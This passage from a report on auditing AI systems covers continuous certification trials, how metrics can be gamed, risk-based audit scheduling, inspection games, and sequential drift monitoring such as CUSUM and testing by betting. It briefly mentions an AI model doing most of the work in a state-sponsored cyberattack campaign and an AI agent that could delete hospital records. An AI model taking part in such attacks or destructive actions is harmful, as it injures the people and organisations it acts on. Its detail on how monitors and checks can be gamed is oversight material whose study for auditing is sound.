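For machine learning, Knoblauch and Großmann built components and plug-ins that extract evidence from Kubeflow, which runs the steps of training and releasing a model, and MLflow, which records training runs and model versions. They describe the results as initial, and they planned a pilot on image recognition for maintaining energy infrastructure. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) tried the successor method on a system that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices to illustrate how an assessment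 would work. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) offers a framework that extends the method to general-purpose models, but reports no trial.

Other European projects have stayed closer to cybersecurity. EMERALD designed four pilots, three for private cloud services and one in finance. It also collects evidence on the fairness and robustness of AI models. However, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Automated cloud certification with EMERALD* lists the full integration of AI-specific requirements as an open question. DNV's *CertifAI* describes a project that ran until August 2026, with five trials of continuous cybersecurity certification in settings such as rail systems and maritime drones.

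These trials show that evidence can travel automatically from a system to an auditor and lead to a verdict. None of them followed an AI system through months of real use and counted the deviations that the checks caught and missed. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue similarly in *AI Certification* that the procedures for AI certification in general are largely in place but the testing tools and metrics are still under development.

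### One-time and continuous assessment compared

In a conventional audit, auditors interview staff, observe work, read documents and judge what they find. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, such audits typically take place every six to twelve months. In continuous certification, people make most of the judgements when they set up the process, and software then runs the repeated checks.

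| | One-time assessment | Continuous certification |
|---|---|---|
| Object certified | The system or organisation as the auditor found it | A set of measured values, across successive versions of the system |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews, observations and tests, which an auditor interprets | Logs, datasets, model files and test results, which software compares with bounds |
| Validity | Until a fixed date, which for legal certificates can be years away | As long as reports arrive on time and pass |
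| Response to change | A new assessment if the change is large enough, otherwise nothing until the next visit | New measurements after each release; new verification if the scope or measuring code changes |
| Cost | Auditors' and staff time at every visit | Engineering and verification at the start, then little for each check |
| Typical failure | The system changes and the certificate remains valid | The system stays within its bounds but fails at something nobody measures |

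The entries on cost are inferred from how the methods work, because the trials have not published a comparison of actual costs. DNV lists savings in time and money as a goal of CertifAI. If continuous certification took 60 working days to set up and one day a month to maintain, it would take 72 days in its first year. If a manual audit took 15 days, auditing once a year would take much less time than that, but auditing twelve monthly releases would take 180 days. Continuous certification is therefore more likely to save money on systems that change often. According to ETSI, a company with several similar systems can also reuse part of the set-up.

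An organisation can combine the two. In the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, a provider first passes a conventional audit, and the automatic checks then continue alongside it. In the EU-SEC white paper *Continuous auditing certification*, Knoblauch ranks three arrangements by how much assurance they give. The weakest is continuous self-assessment with no outside involvement. The next adds a conventional certificate, and the strongest puts both the certificate and the continuous checks under an independent auditor.

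ETSI's specification also allows self-assessment, in which the provider chooses the measurements, reviews the results and declares that its own system conforms. Even when automated, this is monitoring rather than auditing, so a customer who sees the word "conformant" should ask who made that judgment.

### Certifying only what can be measured

One objection is that the method certifies only what software can measure. ETSI's rules give this objection some support. A law, standard or policy qualifies as a source of requirements only if someone can derive metrics from it. The assessment also excludes any risk that the organisation accepts instead of reducing. Named people responsible for the system decide which risks to accept, although an outside auditor may have to approve the scope.

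Turning a requirement into a number can also leave out part of what it covers. Pannetrat gives the example of a rule that a company must have plans for staying in business during an emergency and test them regularly. Software can't judge such a plan, but it can count how many times a month the company successfully restores data from a backup. That count is useful, but a company could restore its data every week without knowing who would take charge in a flood.

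Something similar happens in one of ETSI's own examples, an AI assistant that summarises customers' support requests. Its answers and logs must contain no readable personal data, but the pass mark allows personal data in up to 0.5% of outputs and log entries, partly because detection tools raise false alarms. The sample report gives a rate of 0.3% and labels the system "conformant", citing one article of the AI Act and one of EU data protection law. At that rate, 300 of every 100,000 outputs and log entries would have detected personal data. A reader could also easily conclude that the system complies fully with both articles, when the report covers only one measurement.

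This objection is a good reason to keep conventional audits for matters that need interpretation, but a weaker reason to reject continuous certification. A narrow claim checked yesterday can be more useful than a broad one checked three years ago. Readers can weigh the narrow claim properly only if the certificate lists what was measured and which risks the organisation accepted.

### Meeting the metric and missing its purpose

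Organizations can also game fixed metrics. The company with the missing postcodes could fill every gap with its head office's postcode. Its syntactic accuracy would rise and it would regain its certificate, but its parcels would go to the wrong place. A hospital could likewise replace missing laboratory results with average values, which would pass the daily check but give the ward model no new information about the patients.

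This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Engineers who get an alarm about missing values will naturally look for the quickest way to stop the alarm. The auditee knows the formula and the bound, usually because it wrote them, and the same check runs every day, whereas a visiting auditor can ask an unexpected question.

Auditors can make gaming harder by pairing metrics so that a trick that improves one makes another worse. For example, the company could report returned parcels as well as complete addresses. The raw logs and data can also reveal gaming if someone checks them and notices, for instance, that 900 customers share a postcode. Surprise tests are harder to add because any change to the measuring code requires a new verification. The auditor could get around this by sealing a large pool of tests at the start and having the software pick a few at random each time.

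### Relying on the auditee's evidence

Sealing protects the calculation but not its input data. A sealed program will accurately count the warnings in whatever customer table the company gives it, even a copy cleaned up for the audit. Knoblauch and Großmann would ideally have the company do all data preparation and model training in an environment that the auditor can fingerprint. To cheat, the company would then have to falsify the data it actually works with, which is harder to hide and would damage its own business. ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of its evidence and calls for integrity checks, but does not prescribe a sealed environment.

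A provider might withhold a report to hide bad results, so the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme treats a late report like a failed one. In either case, the provider loses its place in the registry if it does not resolve the problem within a set period. The outside auditor also returns periodically to check that the measuring tools are still trustworthy.

Conventional auditors also depend on the auditee's evidence, but they can ask for records that weren't prepared for the audit. Continuous auditing can similarly draw on a source that the audited team does not control. On the ward, this could be the intensive-care unit's admissions register. If the ward team's report for March covers 50 patients who went to intensive care, but the unit admitted 80 from that ward, 30 patients are missing from the catch-rate calculation.

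## How risk can set the frequency and depth of audits

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring but doesn't set an interval, and in continuous certification the auditee proposes one. A short calculation can provide a starting point by comparing the cost of an audit with the harm a deviation does before the next audit finds it.

### The best interval between audits

Suppose deviations begin at random, at an average rate of r per year. Each one does harm worth h dollars per year until someone notices it. An audit costs c dollars, including the auditee's staff time. Assume for now that every audit finds any deviation present and that someone repairs it at once.

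With an interval of T years there are 1/T audits a year, which cost c/T. Because deviations begin at random times, each lasts half an interval on average and does harm of hT/2. With r deviations a year, the expected total is:

yearly cost = c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, equals zero:

T = √(2c/(rh))

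Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit of the ward model costs $40,000, deviations begin twice a year, and each does harm at a rate of $1.2 million a year. Then 2c is $80,000, rh is $2.4 million, and T is the square root of 1/30, or 0.183 years, which is about 67 days.

| Interval | Audits per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $2,080,000 | $23,000 | $2,103,000 |
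| One month | $480,000 | $100,000 | $580,000 |
| 67 days | $219,000 | $219,000 | $438,000 |
| Three months | $160,000 | $300,000 | $460,000 |
| One year | $40,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,240,000 |

The hospital doesn't need to audit exactly every 67 days. Auditing quarterly raises the total cost by only 5%, and doubling or halving the 67-day interval raises it by 25%. Yearly audits look cheap in the hospital's accounts but nearly triple the total cost.

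Slow repairs add harm that no audit schedule can remove. If the hospital needs 30 days to fix each deviation after finding it, the expected harm rises by about $197,000 a year regardless of how often it audits. The best audit interval stays the same, but faster repairs might then be a better use of money than more audits.

### What a deeper audit is worth

Real audits miss some deviations. Suppose each audit finds a given deviation with probability p, independently of earlier audits. On average, the deviation then lasts half an interval until the first audit and another (1 − p)/p intervals after it, for a total of T(1/p − 1/2). If p is one half, the average duration is 1.5T, three times as long as when audits catch every deviation. The best interval falls from 67 days to about 38, and the yearly total rises from $438,000 to $759,000.

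The same algebra shows how much a deeper audit is worth. An audit that costs c and finds deviations with probability p leads to the same yearly total as a perfect audit that costs c(2/p − 1). The hospital should therefore be willing to pay up to $120,000 for an audit that finds every deviation if the alternative is a $40,000 audit that finds half of them. If the cheaper audit already finds 90%, a perfect one is worth only 22% more than the cheaper one costs.

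These results assume that each audit has an independent chance of detecting a deviation, which is often untrue when an auditor repeats the same test. Suppose the test always detects half of the deviations and never detects the rest. Only the detectable deviations, which occur once a year, should then affect the schedule, and the best interval between audits lengthens to about 94 days. An auditor who misses half of all deviations therefore needs to know why before deciding whether to audit more often or change the tests.

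Audits can also raise false alarms. *Optimal scheduling of inspections* presents a scheduling model for medical screening that allows for both kinds of error. In the simpler calculation here, if one audit in ten raises a false alarm that costs $100,000 to investigate, the average cost of an audit rises from $40,000 to $50,000, and the best interval grows to about 75 days.

Monitoring between audits makes a larger difference. If it promptly catches three quarters of deviations, only one every two years is left for the auditor to find. The best interval doubles to 133 days and the yearly total halves, so the monitoring would be worth up to $219,000 a year to the hospital. But the deviations that monitoring misses may be unusually harmful. If each does four times as much harm per year as the average deviation, the best interval is 67 days again.

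### Dividing a budget among many systems

Most auditors have a fixed budget and many systems to audit, so the aim is to minimise total harm, the sum of rhT/2 over all systems, while keeping total spending, the sum of c/T, within the budget. Total harm is lowest when each system's audit interval T is proportional to √(c/(rh)). If all audits cost the same, a system with a hundred times the risk (rh) should be audited ten times as often.

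In the earlier example, the ward model carried twenty times the risk of the appointments model. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so a hospital that can afford eleven audits in two years should do nine on the ward model and two on the appointments model. Dividing the audits in proportion to risk would leave the appointments model unaudited for nearly four years at a time. It would also lead to exactly as much expected harm as an even split, about 40% more than the nine-and-two split, because each additional audit of the same system shortens the detection delay by less than the one before.

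### Estimating risk for a new system

An auditor might estimate r and h for a telephone billing system from years of records. A new AI system has no such records, and NIST's workshops on monitoring did not settle how often to repeat a check. A first year without deviations is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that averages two deviations a year still has a 14% chance of having none in its first year. Auditors can also count only the deviations that someone found, so a system that nobody examines will appear reliable. After a large update, much of the old record no longer applies.

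Harm is at least as hard to estimate. It depends on who uses the system and for what, and a rare disaster that has never happened may account for most of the average. The square root reduces the effect of bad estimates. If the true value of h could be anywhere from $120,000 to $12 million, the best interval lies between 211 and 21 days, so a hundredfold uncertainty about harm becomes a tenfold uncertainty about timing. A hospital that chose 67 days would pay 74% more than necessary at either extreme, which is a lot, but less than the excess from yearly audits in the original example. One sensible response is to start with short intervals and lengthen them as clean audits accumulate.

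Audits at regular intervals don't suit deviations that have a known cause or that do their damage at once. If every deviation in the ward model came from one of the supplier's four yearly updates, an audit straight after each update would cost $160,000 a year and leave almost no delay before each deviation is audited. The formula assumes that harm builds up over time, so it is little help with an AI agent that could delete a hospital's records in a minute. That risk should be handled with tests before release and limits on what the agent can do.

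### When the auditee reacts to the schedule

The calculation so far treats deviations as accidents, but some are deliberate. A supplier might skip a test to save money or postpone an update until the auditor has left. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to comply and the other decides whether to inspect.

Suppose a supplier must retest its model every month at a cost of $5,000, and pays a $50,000 penalty if an inspector discovers a skipped test. If the inspector visits on a known date every tenth month, the supplier can avoid the penalty by testing only in that month. If the inspector instead visits at random, with slightly more than a 10% chance each month, skipping a test costs the supplier more on average than it saves. The random schedule therefore gets the inspector ten months of testing instead of one, with nearly the same number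 of visits.

Random visits work only if the supplier believes they will happen. An inspector who expects everyone to comply has no reason to pay for a visit, and once visits stop, suppliers have no reason to comply. A contract or law that fixes the rate of visits in advance solves this problem. Random visits can also fail when the budget is very small. At a 5% chance of a visit, the supplier in the example would skip every test, whereas an announced visit would still secure one month of testing. Lazear similarly concluded in 2006 that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

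In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) analysed a case in which inspections also provide information. A firm's quality is either high or low. If the firm makes an effort a, low quality becomes high at rate λa and high quality becomes low at rate λ(1 − a). Because a is always below 1, even a diligent firm's quality sometimes becomes low, as a carefully maintained model can still drift. The firm profits from its reputation, meaning the public's belief about its quality, and an inspection reveals its actual quality. The regulator commits in advance to the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the firm working at full effort, taking the value of information into account.

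If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, the best schedule is random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. This removes any incentive for what Varas and colleagues call "window dressing", where a firm makes an effort just before an announced visit and relaxes afterwards. If the regulator mainly wants information, periodic reviews are better. Everyone knows the firm's quality immediately after an inspection, so another visit would reveal little at first but becomes more useful as that knowledge goes out of date.

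When both matter, the best schedule has two stages. After an inspection, a firm gets a fixed "holiday" without inspections. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately, and each of the others faces a constant chance of inspection. For example, a regulator of 100 hospitals might leave each one alone for six months after an audit, then audit 30% of them immediately and give the rest a 5% chance of an audit each month.

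For AI systems, this suggests scheduling checks for drift, which nobody chooses, and randomising checks on things the auditee controls, such as whether staff actually review the ward model's list. An update should end the inspection-free period early, though, because it can make the last inspection's findings outdated at once, while the theoretical model assumes they lose value only gradually.

Different assumptions lead to different schedules. Varas and colleagues leave out fines and expect that direct monetary incentives would favour predictable inspections. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspected party can report its own lapses, and the inspector achieves the most compliance with periodic visits that stop while a reported lapse lasts. *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* considers effort that makes accidents rarer, and finds that the best schedule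 depends on when past accidents happened. These results come from mathematical models, not trials, but they give an auditor reasons to ask whether the auditee must report incidents and to revise the schedule after an incident.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best evidence that targeting inspections by risk reduces harm comes from workplace safety. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces it is responsible for, even with help from state agencies. One OSHA programme listed workplaces with high injury rates, which Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* puts at typically two to four times the national average. Between 1999 and 2014, OSHA randomly chose some of the listed workplaces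 for inspection, which allowed a fair comparison with the rest.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each OSHA inspection led, on average, to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, or 9%, over the next five years. They then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the most preventable injuries, and almost that many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries.

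The small difference in results between these two rules matters for AI audits. Auditors should ideally choose the system that an audit would improve most, which may not be the most dangerous one. A dangerous system may already have excellent checks, or an owner who will ignore the findings. But auditors can estimate danger more easily than improvement, and at OSHA, choosing by danger worked almost as well.

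An earlier California study, also based on random inspections, had a similar result. Claims Journal's *Study* (2012) reports 9.4% fewer injuries at inspected companies, with no measurable effect on their jobs, sales, credit ratings or survival. This partly addresses the concern that inspections burden firms more than they help, though the study did not examine the burden of AI audits.

The doubling is less certain than the 9% because it was calculated from past data, and OSHA has not tested the new rule in a trial. Once firms know the rule, they might change how they behave or what they report, which Johnson and colleagues discuss in an appendix. OSHA also had injury records from thousands of broadly comparable workplaces, which AI auditors do not have. The study therefore supports ranking AI systems by risk more strongly than using any particular score to do so.

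### Why low-risk systems still need some audits

A risk score depends on the quality of the reports behind it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses firms whose low rates reflect inaccurate reports or whose dangerous conditions have not yet hurt anyone badly.

OSHA's current targeting rules guard against this. According to Claims Journal (2025), OSHA may select workplaces for inspection if their injury rates are high or rising, but also if their rates are well below the industry average or they failed to file the required form. Similarly, an AI auditor might visit a hospital that reports no incidents from a model that similar hospitals have had trouble with.

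Random sampling of the lowest tier catches errors that nobody suspects. Suppose an auditor classifies 400 systems as low-risk, assuming that about 1% of them are deviating at any time. If the true share is 5%, 20 systems are deviating, and an auditor who visits only high-risk systems would miss them. A random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20. If none of the 60 is deviating, the auditor has good grounds for keeping the low score. These audits can be shallow, as long as they can detect such deviations.

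### Proposed schedules for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* bases how often to audit companies that build the most capable models mainly on how fast things change. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a company's own auditors, who report to its board.

| Matter under review | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Gomez and colleagues |
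|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Every six or twelve months | Every year |
| Releases and incidents | After each event | A rapid review of six to eight weeks; repeat audits every three or six months after a serious incident |
| Model behaviour and dangerous capabilities | Continuous monitoring of behaviour in use; reviews at training runs and releases | Every three or six months for the areas of highest risk |
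| Access controls, logging and configuration | Continuous monitoring of fast-changing settings; periodic review of overall security | Continuous auditing where automation is practical; yearly for stable controls |

Rate of change is a reasonable first guide, because parts that change often have more chances to deviate, which raises r. Used alone, it would prioritize a chatbot's greeting that changes every week over the controls on who can copy the model, which may change once a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also considers the effect on risk, the uncertainties and the intended assurance level.

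The interval formula shows why these proposals combine several kinds of check. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a thorough audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more. At $1 million, a yearly audit is best if rh is $2 million a year. If rh were $200 million a year, the best interval would be 37 days, which is shorter than the audit itself. The company would need cheaper checks to catch most deviations quickly, and could keep the deep audits for what those checks can't detect.

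*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes downgrading a certificate, pending review, when there is a material change to a condition it rests on, such as the model version or safety settings. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on which changes are material, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds.

### Fixed and rolling audit plans

A company's internal auditors decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to audit each area in it. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues compare a fixed annual plan, an annual plan with periodic updates, and a rolling plan that changes whenever the risks do.

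They consider the fixed plan inadequate for frontier AI companies and treat periodic updates as the minimum. They cite Anthropic's reports on cyberattacks as an example. In August 2025, the company described attackers who used its model but directed the operations themselves. By November, it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work. Auditors following a plan from that summer could have ranked the risk too low for months. Revising a plan also takes little work, mostly from the chief auditor, while each additional audit occupies a whole team and the engineers it interviews.

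Gomez and colleagues report that audits across industries commonly cover high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. They doubt that yearly audits are enough for fast-changing AI risks, since major models come out roughly every 110 days. More frequent audits would keep the findings current, but repeated interviews and document requests can exhaust the teams responsible for safety.

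Under the square-root rule, a system with one-ninth the risk of another should be audited one-third as often. The range of risks at an AI company is probably much wider than that, so the common pattern gives low-risk areas more attention than the formula would. This is a reasonable precaution given how uncertain the risk scores are, but it would be harder to justify if a shortage of auditors made the most dangerous systems wait a year for an audit.

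The sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues also shows how risk can determine an audit's depth. It allots 100 working days to auditing a company's tests for dangerous hacking abilities, and calls for access to model performance data, test methods and the people who ran the tests. It allots 80 days to auditing incident response, with logs, exercise results and interviews as evidence. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has yet shown that a 100-day audit would find more problems than a 50-day one.

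### Risk tiers for bank models

Banks have long used statistical models to set credit limits and detect fraud, and their regulators offer the most developed example of risk-based validation. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which sets out the current US approach and replaces guidance from 2011.

Under the guidance, a bank grades a model by its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is the model's weight in the bank's decisions, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that manage financial risk or meet legal requirements generally count as riskier. Inherent risk is a separate factor that covers the model's complexity, assumptions and data. A bank may only need to keep a model it considers immaterial on a list,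 monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models call for more rigorous testing and oversight.

The Federal Reserve sets no fixed timetable for validation. Timing and frequency can vary with a model's purpose, its method, how often and how extensively it changes, and the limits of the data. The Federal Reserve expects validation before first use in most cases, but accepts that a bank with an urgent need might use a model before validating it, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance is not enforceable and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, notes an earlier clarification that community banks need not validate their models every year.

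Under the guidance, banks should assess risk across all their models as well as one by one, because models may share data, assumptions or methods. The interval formula leaves out this shared risk because it treats each system separately. If ten of a hospital's tools rely on the same rented language model, a single bad update could affect all ten, and the total harm would be the sum of the harm from each tool. A thorough audit of the shared model may then be worth more than ten shallow audits of the tools.

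The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess them. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation and tighter limits on autonomy.

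This framework doesn't bind banks either. It sets no supervisory expectations for them, though examiners are to match their work to the importance of each use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, are taking a similar approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI in September 2026.

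## How to monitor continuously with a controlled rate of false alarms

Checking a system more often shortens the detection delay, but every check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the hospital tests every day whether its model has become less accurate, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If nothing has changed and the daily results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

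1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

When a test with a 5% false alarm rate is run repeatedly, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is almost 100%. The test is sound, but its 5% rate applies to a single use on a fixed amount of data.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in pipelines where one language model grades another's answers. It tested what it calls the industry default, a rolling z-test that compares recent results with a baseline. On streams without drift, the test raised false alarms 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another.

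The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With 30 tests, each gets a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, and the total stays below 5%. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses this method for a fixed schedule of reviews. The method suits an auditor who plans twelve monthly checks, but not a monitor with no end date, because each test's share shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows. Each review also uses only a recent window of data, so weak evidence doesn't accumulate from month to month.

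### Control charts and CUSUM

Manufacturers faced the same problem long before AI and addressed it with control charts, which plot a measurement over time between two limits, often three standard deviations above and below its usual average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside these limits by chance, so a chart updated daily gives roughly one false alarm a year. A control chart shows a large jump at once, but a small, lasting rise can go unnoticed for a long time because each point is checked separately.

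CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds small deviations together. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. Suppose a language model gives a reason for each name on the ward's list, and a nurse checks ten randomly chosen reasons a day. The specification allows 5% of reasons to be wrong, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 10%. The nurse keeps a running score, adding 0.69 for each wrong reason and subtracting 0.054 for each correct one, and resets the score to zero whenever it would go negative. The score tends to fall at a 5% error rate and rise at 10%. The nurse raises an alarm when the score passes a limit.

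A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay. In this example, raising the limit by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and adds about 111 cases, or 11 days, to the delay.

The difficulty is choosing the limit. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) applied the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, to customer-service records from two companies. The test detected a real change in one company's records and gave no false alarm on the other's. But in *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), the test raised false alarms in 99.6% of simulated data streams when run with a software library's default settings. *Who Drifted* calibrated the test properly and got few false alarms, but the test then missed a subtle drift.

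Even a well-tuned CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. Its guarantee covers the average run length, the average number of cases before a false alarm. That may be good enough if an alarm takes an hour of a nurse's time, but it is less suitable if an alarm suspends a certificate.

### Testing by betting

A newer approach limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Monitoring software starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before the nurse checks each reason, the software bets that the reason will be wrong, at odds that are fair if exactly 5% of reasons are wrong. While the error rate is at or below 5%, the stake does not grow on average, so a large increase is evidence that the rate has risen above 5%.

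Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this formula for each case:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(z − ε))

Here ε is the tolerated error rate, 0.05, and z is 1 for a wrong reason and 0 for a correct one. The bet size λ must depend only on earlier cases and stay below 1/ε so that the stake never becomes negative. With λ = 1.05, a wrong reason doubles the stake and a correct one multiplies it by 0.947. At an error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. At 3%, it is 0.98, so the stake shrinks on average.

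The software raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, as an example with 1,000 hospitals shows. Each hospital starts with a stake of 1, has a true error rate of 5%, and stops betting if its stake reaches 20. Because the bets are fair, the expected total stays at 1,000 however long the hospitals continue. If more than 50 hospitals reached 20 on average, they alone would hold more than 1,000 on average, which is impossible because no stake can be negative. So on average, at most 50 of the 1,000 hospitals, or 5%, ever raise a false alarm. More generally, Ville's inequality states that raising an alarm at 1/α keeps the lifetime probability of a false alarm at or below α.

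The hospital can therefore check the stake after every case without using up any of its allowance for false alarms. After an alarm and a repair, it starts again with a stake of 1 and a new 5% allowance.

The method is closely related to CUSUM. The nurse's CUSUM scores, 0.69 and −0.054, are the natural logarithms of 2 and 0.947. Stopping the CUSUM score at zero is like topping the stake up to 1 whenever it falls below that. These top-ups speed up detection, but they make the bets better than fair, so the lifetime guarantee no longer holds.

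The absence of an alarm does not prove compliance, because the stake also stays low when there is too little evidence. Timans and colleagues show that betting in the opposite direction can establish that the error rate is below the limit. That conclusion applies to future data only if the data never shift, which an auditor cannot assume.

### How long an alarm takes

If the true error rate is 10%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207 per case. The alarm level of 20 has a logarithm of 3.00, so the stake reaches it after about 3.00 / 0.0207 = 145 cases. No other constant bet reaches the alarm level sooner on average. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the general formula, the logarithm of the alarm level divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the actual distribution differs from the tolerated one.

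The wait for an alarm depends strongly on the size of the deviation. The table is for a tolerated rate of 5%, the best constant bet for each true rate, and a deviation present from the start.

| True error rate | A wrong reason multiplies the stake by | Labelled cases until the alarm | Time at ten cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2 | about 3,020 | 10 months |
| 7% | 1.4 | about 800 | 80 days |
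| 10% | 2 | about 145 | 2 weeks |
| 20% | 4 | about 21 | 2 days |

Halving the excess error from two percentage points to one nearly quadruples the wait to detect it. An increase in rare failures also takes many cases to detect. If a hospital tolerates one failure per thousand runs of an AI agent, detecting that the rate has doubled takes about 7,700 labelled runs.

The alarm level of 20 is only a convention. Suppose the rise to 10% causes $1.2 million of harm a year, as assumed earlier for the ward model, and a false alarm costs $100,000 to investigate. Raising the level to 100 would delay the alarm by eight days and add about $26,000 of harm per deviation, while saving at most $4,000 in expected false-alarm costs. Lowering it to 10 would prevent about $11,000 of harm per deviation and add at most $5,000 in expected false-alarm costs, so this hospital should accept a higher chance of a false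 alarm than the usual 5%.

Nobody knows the true error rate in advance, so the software has to learn how much to bet. Under the rule used by Timans and colleagues, it bets nothing while the average of past errors is at or below the limit. It bets more as the average rises, and less when the errors vary widely.

### Monitoring the error rate directly

The method of Timans and colleagues makes no assumption about how the data will change. It needs an error measure that ranges from 0 to 1, and a label for each case it uses. It responds to errors, so a harmless change in the inputs does not trigger an alarm.

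One of their experiments used a detector that flags images unlike those in its training data. They mixed a growing share of house-number photographs into a stream of ordinary images, tolerated a 10% error rate and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm. With betting based on the latest 50 images, the average delay was 349 images, and none of the 50 trials produced a false alarm at any setting of the detector. A simple average of the latest 50 errors had a delay of only 77 images, but its false-alarm rate exceeded 10% at 71% of the settings.

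The guarantee was less useful in their test on satellite images, where land use changed naturally over five years. The betting method took 239 simulated days to detect the rise in errors, while a running average over the past year took 137. The running average exceeded its false-alarm limit in only 3% of settings. An auditor who can tolerate an occasional false alarm might reasonably prefer the running average there.

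Labelling more cases at each step also shortens the delay but requires more labels in total. In the house-number experiment, increasing the labels per step from 1 to 50 cut the delay from 349 steps to 131 but raised the number of labels used from 349 to about 6,550.

### Using a few labels and many predictions

Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses provisional labels from another model and corrects them with a few true ones.

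For example, suppose a second language model judges 1,500 of the ward's reasons and marks 8% as wrong. A nurse checks another 100 and finds 10% wrong, but the second model marks only 7% of those as wrong. The second model's rate is three percentage points too low on the reasons the nurse checked, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. The correction is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes the estimate noisier.

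Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step of their experiments. When they gradually added noise to images, the true error rate passed its limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only the true labels did so at about step 800, and a method with no true labels never did. In a question-answering test with a language model, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 530. The timing of their method's alarm also depended on the quality of the second model. With GPT-4.1 providing the labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

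The method cut the delay by 12% to 20% in the two main comparisons, and by more with a strong second model. False alarms stayed below the target in the language-model test. But the standard settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an auditor who wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

The method also tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a late deviation. If the nurse checks ten reasons a day for a year and 5% are wrong, and the rate then jumps to 10%, the average takes three more months to reach 6%. Restarting the average periodically would reduce this problem, but each restart would need its own share of the false-alarm allowance.

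### Betting on ranks

Conformal martingales apply betting to the question of whether new cases still resemble old ones. The software gives each case a score for strangeness, such as the difference between the prediction and the outcome. It then ranks the new case among reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bet on any particular group of ranks is fair. After a shift, new cases tend to have unusually high or low ranks, and the stake can grow. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for a fair game.)

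A basic conformal martingale also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. No alarm is needed, because young adults were common in the training data and their risk is easier to predict. WATCH therefore runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. When it detects a shift, WATCH gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new patients, and the main martingale raises an alarm only if the results still look unusual after this adjustment. If both martingales signal a change, the likely cause is an input shift too large to adjust for. If only the main one does, concept drift is more likely.

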